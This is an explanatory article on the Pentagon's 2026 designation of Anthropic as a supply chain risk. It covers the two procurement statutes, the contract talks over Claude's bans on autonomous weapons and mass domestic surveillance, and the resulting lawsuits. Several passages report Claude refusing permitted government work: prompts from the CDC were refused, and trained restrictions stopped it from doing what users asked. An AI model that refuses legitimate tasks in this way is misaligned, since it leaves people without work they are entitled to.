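# The Pentagon's Designation of Anthropic as a Supply Chain Risk

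## Anthropic's work for the Pentagon before the dispute

On February 27, 2026, US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced on X that the Pentagon would designate the American AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. The label covers the risk that someone will sabotage or subvert technology the government buys, and this is its first reported use against a US company. The Pentagon formalized the designation under two laws in early March. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The company sued in two courts. On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled the designation under one law illegal, but on September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13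 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) assessed its chances. A related case in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, was also pending in October, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026). The Pentagon says it no longer uses Anthropic's products.

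### The parties

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. The San Francisco company is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its board may weigh safety and the effects on society alongside profit. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the California case, gives the company's public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reported that the company had more than 300,000 business customers in March 2026 and called it a market leader in AI for programming. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, often writes and speaks about the dangers of AI, and he negotiated with the Pentagon in person.

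Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, and Emil Michael, its Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, were on the other side. Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language with Amodei from December 2025 onward and later wrote the four-page memorandum giving the Pentagon's reasons for the designation.

The Pentagon's name under a 1949 statute is the Department of Defense, but an executive order of September 2025 introduced the name Department of War. Three appeals judges wrote that the department "now calls itself" the Department of War, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The court papers therefore refer to the Department of Defense and its secretary, Hegseth, as the Department of War and the Secretary of War.

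### What Claude is and how it reached the military

Claude is a family of large language models that Anthropic first launched in March 2023. Developers train such a model on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns patterns in language. The trained model answers what a user types, called a prompt, by drawing from a range of probable continuations rather than following fixed rules. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and a model sometimes gives false information with no sign of doubt.

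With the right tools, Claude can also act as an agent that looks things up, writes and runs code, and works through a long task with little supervision. In the D.C. Circuit's September 25 decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a user could set up Claude to identify a military target, decide that the target meets the criteria for an attack, and launch the strike, all without a person taking part.

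Claude reached the military mainly through other companies. On November 7, 2024, Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir, a data analytics company with many defense customers, and Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing arm of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) reported that the partners wanted intelligence and defense agencies to use Claude to process large amounts of data, spot patterns and trends, and review documents. Claude ran inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's servers. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that the Palantir system was among the company's most strictly vetted, rated Impact Level 6. The Pentagon uses impact levels to grade cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell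 AI* says Level 6 covers information up to "secret", one step below top secret.

In government purchasing, a prime contractor contracts directly with the government, and a subcontractor supplies the prime contractor for that work. When Palantir sells the military a system with Claude inside it, Palantir is the prime contractor and Anthropic is roughly a subcontractor. Other defense contractors also built Claude into what they sold the government, or used Anthropic's technology to make it. Losing the Pentagon as a direct customer would therefore end only part of Anthropic's military business. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in 2026 the Pentagon canceled its own contracts with Anthropic and also prohibited other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

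Anthropic was the first "frontier" lab, meaning a developer of the most capable models, that officials allowed on classified networks, according to NPR's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026). Pentagon officials said they had cleared OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI for such systems only after the feud with Anthropic began. In February 2026 Anthropic said the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, among other uses. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had also used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, but NPR had not independently confirmed this.

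The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers, in March 2025. Anthropic announced the models publicly that June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). It built them using feedback from government users and made them available only to people who work in classified environments. They are better than the ordinary Claude at interpreting intelligence and defense documents, languages and dialects important to security agencies, and technical data on cyberattacks. They also "refuse less" when given classified material. An ordinary commercial model may decline to discuss a secret document or a military operation, which makes it a poor tool for an intelligence analyst.

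### Clearances and contracts up to August 2025

The government vetted Anthropic several times as this work grew. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's August ruling in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account. Lin treated the facts below as undisputed.

The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A facility clearance allows a company, rather than an individual employee, to support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, approved Claude under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), the government's security review for cloud products. The approval covered FedRAMP High and the Pentagon's Impact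 Levels 4 and 5, the highest grades for unclassified information, including "controlled" information that is sensitive but not secret.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, the company's first direct agreement with that office. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* dates the announcement to July 14 and describes the deal as a "prototype other transaction agreement", which lets the Pentagon pay for research and prototypes without all the rules of an ordinary contract. Anthropic was to identify where its models could help most, build prototypes and adapt them to the Pentagon's own data, and work with defense experts on how adversaries might misuse AI. Bowden (2025) reported in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* that Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards of the same size.

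Civilian agencies were also arranging to use Claude. The week before that award, Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research, would give more than 10,000 staff access to Claude. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to civilian executive agencies, Congress and the courts.

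Lin concluded that the Pentagon evidently did not regard Anthropic's two restrictions as a security risk when it cleared the company, since they were already in force. She also found no sign in the Pentagon's files that it had identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026. This is strong evidence of what officials believed in 2025, but weaker evidence about the model itself. A FedRAMP review concerns the security of a cloud product, and a facility clearance concerns the company's fitness for secret work. Neither establishes whether a language model will carry out a lawful order that its maker dislikes, which became one of the Pentagon's worries in 2026.

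### What the military terms allowed and what they forbade

Anthropic's usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with Claude. The civilian version prohibits, among other things, designing weapons, exploiting weaknesses in other people's software and watching people without their consent. An army or intelligence service could hardly work under those terms, so Anthropic wrote looser ones for them. By January 2026, the policy that the Pentagon's partner platforms had accepted allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection.

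Two uses stayed forbidden throughout:

- lethal autonomous warfare, by which Anthropic means the use of Claude to wage lethal warfare without human oversight;
- mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic said it barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons because the model was not reliable enough, and for mass domestic surveillance because existing law had not foreseen what AI makes possible. As worded, the bans still allowed much military work, including intelligence on foreigners and operations in which people keep control over lethal force.

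Both limits were contractual. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov includes a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic could have complained of a breach of contract but could not have switched Claude off.

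The software also had other kinds of limits, and the two courts gave them very different weight. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles and values, and has blocked it from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, stressed that such restrictions had "on more than one occasion" stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

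In the California case, the government's lawyers repeatedly cited one such incident, in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The CDC was using the general commercial model, however, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem after learning of it. The episode shows that behavior learned in training can interfere with legitimate government work, but not that Anthropic had built the two military restrictions into Claude Gov. Lin found no indication that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence.

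### Political friction in 2025

Anthropic's relations with the White House worsened as the Pentagon adopted more of the company's technology. In January 2025 Amodei called Stargate, an AI investment project that President Trump had promoted, "chaotic", and he opposed Trump's repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. That spring Anthropic lobbied Congress against a measure to stop states from regulating AI. In June Amodei called the measure "far too blunt an instrument" in The New York Times. Semafor reported in May that Trump officials also resented Anthropic for hiring people from the Biden administration, including Biden's AI adviser, Ben Buchanan.

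David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was the administration's most prominent critic of Anthropic. He counted the company among the AI "doomers" whose fears, he believed, led them to support overly restrictive regulation. In October 2025 he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", by which he meant that Anthropic talked up the dangers of AI to get rules that favored it. In a blog post that month, Amodei disputed what he called "inaccurate claims" and pointed to views he shared with Vice President JD Vance. In December he met Trump officials and several senators to repair relations.

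The Wall Street Journal reported that officials close to Sacks had looked into whether Claude was "woke AI", and in July Trump signed an executive order against "woke" AI in the federal government. By September, Anthropic's usage policy was also causing friction because its limits on surveillance conflicted with work at the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Anthropic did publicly support the administration's AI Action Plan, which called for wider use of AI across the government.

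The July agreement and the August offer both came after the fight over state regulation, so Anthropic had not yet lost its government work over that quarrel. A central issue in court became how far hostility to the company's views motivated the designation. Katsas and the majority in Washington held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, not because it favored regulation. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic.

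## The two laws behind the label and their use before 2026

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two procurement laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Defense keep a supplier out of national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), gives the head of any executive agency a similar power over a much wider range of technology. Congress wrote both laws to guard against espionage and sabotage, but it defined the risk differently in each, and much of the later litigation was about those definitions.

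In ordinary usage, "supply chain risk" is a loose term. GAO, the audit office of Congress, lists hidden malicious code, counterfeit parts, production breakdowns, unqualified service providers and defective software among the threats to federal information systems. Both laws are narrower and require somebody to be in a position to interfere with the technology. The dispute over Anthropic was largely about what kind of interference counts and who has to be responsible for it.

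### Section 3252

Section 3252 began as Section 806 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2011, the yearly law that sets military policy. A 2010 Senate report warned that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had exposed the Pentagon to attacks on its systems and networks, a passage the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in its August ruling. The Pentagon buys chips, routers and software from makers all over the world, so an enemy can tamper with a product long before the military uses it.

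The Pentagon took almost three years to write a rule for using the new power. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2013) gave the malicious insertion of software code as an example of the threat. Congress dealt with counterfeit parts partly in separate provisions, such as Section 833 of the 2013 defense act, which the National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019) lists among supply chain laws.

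Section 806 began as a pilot program. Congress extended it to September 30, 2018, and told the Pentagon to report on how well it worked, according to the legislative explanation reprinted by Wifcon, a website on federal contracting. In August 2018, weeks before the power was due to expire, Congress made it permanent through Section 881 of the 2019 defense act, which Wifcon also reprints. The law has been numbered section 3252 since January 2022.

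The current text, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* in the U.S. Code, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" could sabotage a covered system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it in order to spy on it, block it, disrupt it or otherwise degrade how it works. The subversion can happen at any stage from design and manufacturing to installation and maintenance. An engineer who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service and hides code in a router bound for a military command center would fit every part of the definition. A company that delivers late or sells buggy software would not, because nobody has set out to subvert anything.

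Congress did not define "adversary", and nothing in Section 3252 limits the word to foreigners. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". An American company could therefore qualify in principle if it were hostile enough, though Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition.

#### What Section 3252 covers

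A covered system is a national security system. Arnold & Porter's *Congress Expands DOD Authority* (2011) explained that the term includes information systems used for intelligence work, for codes and code-breaking connected with national security, and for command and control of military forces, as well as systems that are an integral part of a weapon. The law also reaches a "covered item of supply", meaning information technology that the Pentagon buys to put inside such a system and whose loss of integrity could endanger the system. Claude could be a covered item if it ran inside a classified intelligence platform, but usually would not be if it ran on a personnel department's ordinary office computers.

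Under the 2013 rule, officials could exclude a supplier only from national security systems and the items that go into them, even though the rule put a clause about supply chain risk into every Pentagon contract for information technology, including contracts for off-the-shelf products. Officials used the clause in every contract because parts of an ordinary contract may end up supporting a national security system, and because including it only in the most sensitive contracts would show an enemy which ones to attack. The Department of Defense (2015) restated the limit in the final version of the rule, which confines the power to technology that is a covered system, is part of one or supports one.

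Within those limits, the Secretary has three ways to exclude a supplier:

- reject a source that fails qualification standards meant to reduce supply chain risk;
- reject a source whose proposal gets an unacceptable rating on supply chain risk;
- refuse to let a contractor use a particular subcontractor, or direct the contractor to leave that subcontractor out.

The power over subcontractors mattered most for Anthropic, because Claude reached the military mainly through companies such as Palantir. That power covers only the subcontract, not the contractor's other business. Pentagon regulations exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to a contract. Lin found nothing in Section 3252 that lets the Secretary bar a company from other agencies' work or make every defense contractor, including those that do not work on covered systems, drop the company.

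#### What the Secretary must do first

Before using the power, the Secretary must:

1. consult procurement officials or other relevant officials in the Pentagon;
2. find in writing that national security requires the exclusion, because it would make the supply chain safer;
3. find in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available";
4. notify the congressional defense committees, and for some intelligence systems the intelligence committees too, with a summary of the risk assessment and a discussion of the milder measures considered and why they would not do.

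Until December 2024, the Secretary needed a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's top acquisition official and its chief information officer. They had to base it on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence and find a "significant" risk to a covered system. The acquisition official also had to agree with the Secretary's written finding. Congress replaced these requirements with the duty to consult and removed a rule that had reserved the decision for senior officials.

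Congress still expects a summary of a risk assessment in the notice it receives, although the law no longer specifies who must write it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon's regulations still require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence before any designation. An agency generally has to follow its regulations until it changes them, so the requirement still applied to Hegseth in 2026 even though Congress had removed it from the statute.

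Section 3252 does not require the Pentagon to warn the supplier or hear its side. Lin supposed that Congress left out these requirements because most adversaries are foreign and have no right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

The Secretary may keep the reasons secret after finding that disclosing them would endanger national security more than withholding them. In that case, nobody can challenge the exclusion before GAO or in federal court through a bid protest, the usual way for a losing bidder to contest a contract award. The Pentagon must then also confidentially warn other agencies that may face the same risk.

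Covington's *Defense Increases Scrutiny of Supply Chain* (2016) discussed the concern that Section 806 would lead to "de facto debarment", which would shut contractors out of government work without a formal ban. Defense officials replied that they would decide exclusions one procurement at a time. Covington still had some concern, because repeated exclusions with no chance to object could amount to a blanket ban.

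### Section 4713

Congress passed FASCSA in December 2018. A Senate report on the bill warned that "hostile nation states and other bad actors" could reach sensitive and classified information through the technology that agencies buy. The concern was much the same as in 2010, but the definition in Section 4713 does not contain the word "adversary". It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product, so as to surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its operation or the information it holds.

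Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company's main filing in the Washington case, described this as a risk from "adversaries" and "hostile actors", terms the statute does not use. The company had stronger support in the Senate report and in the statute's verbs, since sabotage and malicious tampering both suggest bad intent. The majority in Washington nonetheless held that a supplier's motive does not matter. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, criticizes that reading.

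Section 4713 also covers a much broader range of technology than Section 3252. It applies to "covered articles", which include information technology of every kind, cloud computing, telecommunications equipment and services, and any hardware, software or service with embedded information technology. A chatbot that helps a Pentagon office write job advertisements would normally fall under Section 4713 but not Section 3252.

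An agency head can exclude a supplier in the three ways that Section 3252 allows, and can also declare that the supplier is not a "responsible source". Agencies may award contracts only to responsible sources, so this finding can disqualify a company before anyone compares its price or product with a competitor's.

#### The normal procedure and the urgent exception

Normally, the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must jointly recommend the exclusion because of a "significant supply chain risk". The agency then tells the supplier about the recommendation and, as far as national security and law enforcement allow, the information behind it. The supplier has 30 days to submit evidence and arguments.

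The agency head may decide only after considering any reply and consulting the agency's chief information security officer. As under Section 3252, the agency head must find that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The decision must be in writing and specify its scope, including whether it applies to one procurement or a class of them. Congress then receives the recommendation and an explanation of why milder measures would not work.

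When "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, the agency head may exclude the supplier first and hear from it later. The agency must act within 60 days of the written decision and notify Congress within seven days of acting. As soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency, the agency must give the supplier the notice it skipped, promptly consider any reply, and change the decision if the reply warrants it.

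This exception lets the agency postpone the supplier's hearing but not skip it, and the agency may depart from the normal order only "to the extent necessary". The exception does not list the joint recommendation among the steps that can be delayed, so on a plain reading the two officials must still make it before the agency acts, however urgent the matter.

Congress added several other checks. An agency cannot exclude an otherwise qualified supplier solely because foreigners own it. The agency must review each decision every year and report its use of the power to Congress. The power ends on December 31, 2033, unless Congress renews it.

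#### The other power in the same act

FASCSA contains another way to exclude a supplier, which people easily confuse with Section 4713. The act set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that manages supply chain risk across the government. The council can recommend an "exclusion or removal order", which bars agencies from buying a product or requires them to remove it from their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security issues these orders for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the Pentagon and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Orders from all three can amount to a government-wide ban.

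Anthropic warned in its brief that a Section 4713 designation could start that wider process, since the Pentagon has a seat on the council. Mondaq's *ICYMI Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk*, which reviewed the litigation after the March letters, found that the government had issued no such order against the company.

### Why the designation led to two lawsuits

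The table compares the two laws as they stood when Hegseth used them.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct in the definition | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or other subversion | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or other manipulation |
| Technology covered | National security systems and technology bought for them | Almost all information technology, including cloud services |
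| Who may use the power | The Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| Internal steps | Consultation with relevant officials; Pentagon regulations add an intelligence risk assessment | Joint recommendation by two senior officials; consultation with a third |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary; no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same, plus the scope of the exclusion |
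| Notice to the supplier | None required by the statute | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency may postpone in urgent cases |
| Notice to Congress | Before the exclusion | Before the exclusion, or within seven days after it in urgent cases |
| Expiry | None | December 31, 2033 |
| Court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days of notice |

The last row explains why Anthropic sued twice. Under FASCSA, challenges to a Section 4713 exclusion go directly to the D.C. Circuit. No other court can hear them, except the Supreme Court on review. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Challenges DoW’s Supply Chain Risk Designation* described the Washington case as the appeal that the statute prescribes. The government must give the judges the information it relied on, but the supplier cannot see the classified parts.

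Only the D.C. Circuit may hear a Section 4713 claim, but a company can contest a Section 3252 designation in federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions. Anthropic did so in Northern California, and in the same suit it challenged the announcement and President Trump's order that agencies stop using its products. It could not add its Section 4713 claim to that suit.

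Anthropic filed both cases on March 9, 2026. Because the cases involved different statutes, the two courts could reach opposite results without either formally overruling the other, and a win in one did not cancel the other designation. Lin's ruling therefore left the Section 4713 designation in place, and after the D.C. Circuit's decision the Pentagon could keep enforcing its order to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) explained.

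### Ordinary ways to drop a supplier

The Pentagon did not need either law to stop buying from Anthropic. An agency can end a contract for its own convenience, without accusing the contractor of anything, or for cause after a breach. It can also negotiate with a prime contractor to remove a subcontractor, or decline to award new work to a company it considers irresponsible. Anthropic listed these options in its brief to argue that the Pentagon had less intrusive measures available, and said it had never disputed the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers.

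Agencies usually blacklist a contractor through suspension or debarment. A suspension is a temporary ban, often during an investigation, and a debarment is a longer ban for a set period. Both normally apply across the executive branch. Procurement regulations list the permitted grounds, such as fraud, bribery or a serious failure to perform a contract. An agency may impose a ban only to protect the government's interests, not to punish the company. The company can contest the ban in a formal process.

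A supply chain exclusion is narrower than debarment because it concerns technology purchases and need not extend beyond the agency that imposes it. But the government does not have to prove past misconduct, since both laws concern a risk of future harm. The label is arguably also worse for a company's reputation than debarment for poor performance, because it suggests possible sabotage rather than bad work.

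Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the designation had left it "de facto debarred" from Pentagon work, a phrase Covington had used ten years earlier. The phrase fairly describes the effect within the Pentagon, because the Section 4713 notice applied to all of Anthropic's products and all covered procurements. A formal debarment would normally have covered civilian agencies too, but it would have given Anthropic more chance to defend itself.

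### Was the label used against Huawei?

News reports often compared Anthropic's treatment with that of Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026), for example, called the label a rare designation that the government had previously given only to companies from adversary nations, such as Huawei. The government did exclude Huawei because of fears about its supply chain, so the comparison is right about the motive, but it is misleading about the law.

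Congress banned Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, from federal procurement by naming them in Section 889 of the 2019 defense act. The section stops agencies from buying the two companies' equipment and from contracting with businesses that use it as an important part of their own systems. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, later added their equipment to a list of products that carriers may not buy with federal subsidies. Neither measure involved a finding by the Secretary of Defense under Section 3252 or Section 4713.

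Congress passed Section 889, the ban on Huawei and ZTE, in August 2018, four months before Section 4713 existed. The same defense act made the older Section 806 power permanent. So lawmakers kept a general power to exclude suppliers but still chose to ban these two companies by name.

Like Huawei and ZTE, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky helped inspire Section 4713 but was not a target of it. The Senate report on FASCSA gave all three companies as reasons for passing the law. Antivirus programs have deep access to the computers they protect, and the report described a fear that the Russian government could exploit that access to compromise federal systems. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's software, and Congress then banned it throughout the government in the 2018 defense act.

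#### The Acronis order

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the first published order under FASCSA in September 2025, almost seven years after the act. The order was against Acronis AG, a Swiss company that sells cybersecurity and data protection software. According to Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025), it barred intelligence agencies from buying or using Acronis products. It also required the removal of those products from intelligence systems and from systems that hold "sensitive compartmented information", an especially restricted kind of intelligence.

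Contractors also could no longer supply Acronis products on new or modified contracts to agencies covered by the order or to other agencies that adopted it, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The General Services Administration removed the products from its purchasing schedules.

Anthropic presented Acronis to the D.C. Circuit as a model case for FASCSA, calling it a Russian-backed company that the Kremlin had praised. That may well be why the government acted, but the National Law Review noted that the published order was sparse and contained no reason for the exclusion. The order came from the council's process for exclusion orders, not Section 4713, so it is not an earlier use of the power that Hegseth used against Anthropic.

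### In what sense Anthropic was the first

In a statement quoted in Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), Anthropic described the label as "never before publicly applied to an American company". The word "publicly" is necessary because the Pentagon can use its Section 3252 power in secret. In the 15 years after Congress created that power, the Pentagon could have kept an American subcontractor out of a classified system without the public hearing of it. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm Bloomberg Law's stronger statement that the government had never imposed such a penalty on an American company.

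In another way, the usual claim is too modest, because it implies that the government had already used these laws openly against foreign companies. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that, to its knowledge, the government had never designated any company under Section 4713. Anthropic had an interest in making its case look exceptional, but independent commentators also saw little precedent. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, said Hegseth had relied on a "rarely used procurement authority", and the Yale Journal on Regulation called FASCSA rarely used.

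There also appears to be no publicly confirmed case before 2026 of the Pentagon excluding a named company under Section 3252. Anthropic was therefore probably the first company from any country to be publicly designated under either law.

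## From contract talks to an ultimatum, fall 2025 to February 26, 2026

The talks that ended in the designation began as an attempt to bring Claude to more of the military. In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing GenAI.mil, a platform for giving the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading AI models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic during those discussions to remove every usage restriction on Claude and accept a new contract term letting the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic dated the demand to September 2025 and described it as an abrupt change, because officials had used Claude under the old terms without objecting.

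The "all lawful uses" term would have made the law the only limit on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December 4, 2025, Amodei and Michael argued over those two bans by email while exchanging draft contract language. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

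Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Michael asked Amodei in early December whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse help if hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that officials should check with Anthropic during the attack, which outraged Michael. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every draft the company proposed had allowed missile defense. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) also found that the two sides gave starkly different accounts. Michael later cited a December 4 meeting as the basis for his claim that Anthropic wanted to approve operations.

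### The January 9 memorandum

On January 9, Hegseth extended the demand on Anthropic to every AI supplier in an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all Pentagon contracts for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

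Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted new models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and he told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making a model do what people intend, so Hegseth was accepting in general terms the kind of risk that Anthropic wanted to rule out for two uses. One of his priority projects was developing AI agents to manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

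The memorandum does not mention Anthropic, but it made a compromise harder because Michael could no longer grant the company an exception without departing from the Secretary's written order.

### Anthropic's case for the two limits

Amodei explained the proposed limits to Michael at length in a January 15 email. He wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave", and that the company was not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

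Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. If a language model picks and attacks targets alone, nobody can catch a mistake before it kills soldiers or civilians. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he spoke of "a basic unpredictability" in AI models that developers had not solved. He did not oppose such weapons on principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defense of democracy and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but said it had not accepted.

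Some people with military experience shared this view of the technology. A former general said the company was "not trying to play cute here" (O'Brien, *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*, 2026). The former general also thought chatbots like Claude were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", least of all for fully autonomous weapons (OPB, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*, 2026).

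The argument about surveillance had more to do with law. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record may reveal very little, and people would need an enormous amount of time to piece together millions. AI can combine records about any person automatically and at massive scale. Amodei argued that the existing rules did not anticipate this, so a promise to obey the law protects Americans less than it appears to. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Improving the models could eventually resolve the objection to autonomous weapons, but it would make mass surveillance easier.

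### The Pentagon's case for "all lawful uses"

Pentagon officials said they did not want to do either thing Anthropic prohibited. Sean Parnell, Hegseth's chief spokesperson, wrote on February 26 that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But officials rejected a private supplier's right to set the limits. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," one of them told Albergotti, adding that the Pentagon had to follow US law regardless of Anthropic's policy.

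This argument has considerable merit. Congress, the courts and elected leaders already decide what the military may do, and voters cannot remove a company's chief executive who decides differently. Contract terms can also be vague. An officer might have to decide during an operation how much surveillance counts as "mass" surveillance, or how closely a person must supervise a weapon. If every AI company wrote its own restrictions, the answer might depend on which model the officer was using.

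Anthropic's proposed exception for missile defense did not satisfy Michael. He wrote in an email that the Pentagon saw "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons. A court released the email on June 30, and The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quoted it. An automated interceptor is also an autonomous weapon, so by allowing it Anthropic had accepted that Claude could sometimes be trusted with such weapons, though the company would still have decided which ones.

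The Pentagon's position was weaker on surveillance. If mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, as Parnell wrote, a contract that also prohibited it would not have restricted the military further. But Amodei told Michael that US law permits some domestic surveillance, and his example of purchased data supports him. The "all lawful uses" term would have allowed anything legal, including practices that Parnell may not have counted as mass surveillance. OPB noted that officials had not explained in detail how they wanted to use the technology.

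"Veto" was also a strong word for Anthropic's power. Amodei said he knew of no case in which the two limits had obstructed a military operation, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. But it could perhaps refuse to supply later models, which mattered because the Pentagon wanted each new one within a month.

Officials also pointed to Anthropic's competitors. By late February, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. This showed that the Pentagon could find suppliers on its terms, but it was little evidence of whether Claude or any other model was safe for the two disputed uses. Michael's financial disclosures show that he held stock in xAI, which led to scrutiny of his role as negotiator. However, he was enforcing Hegseth's policy, which applied to every supplier.

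### The dispute becomes public

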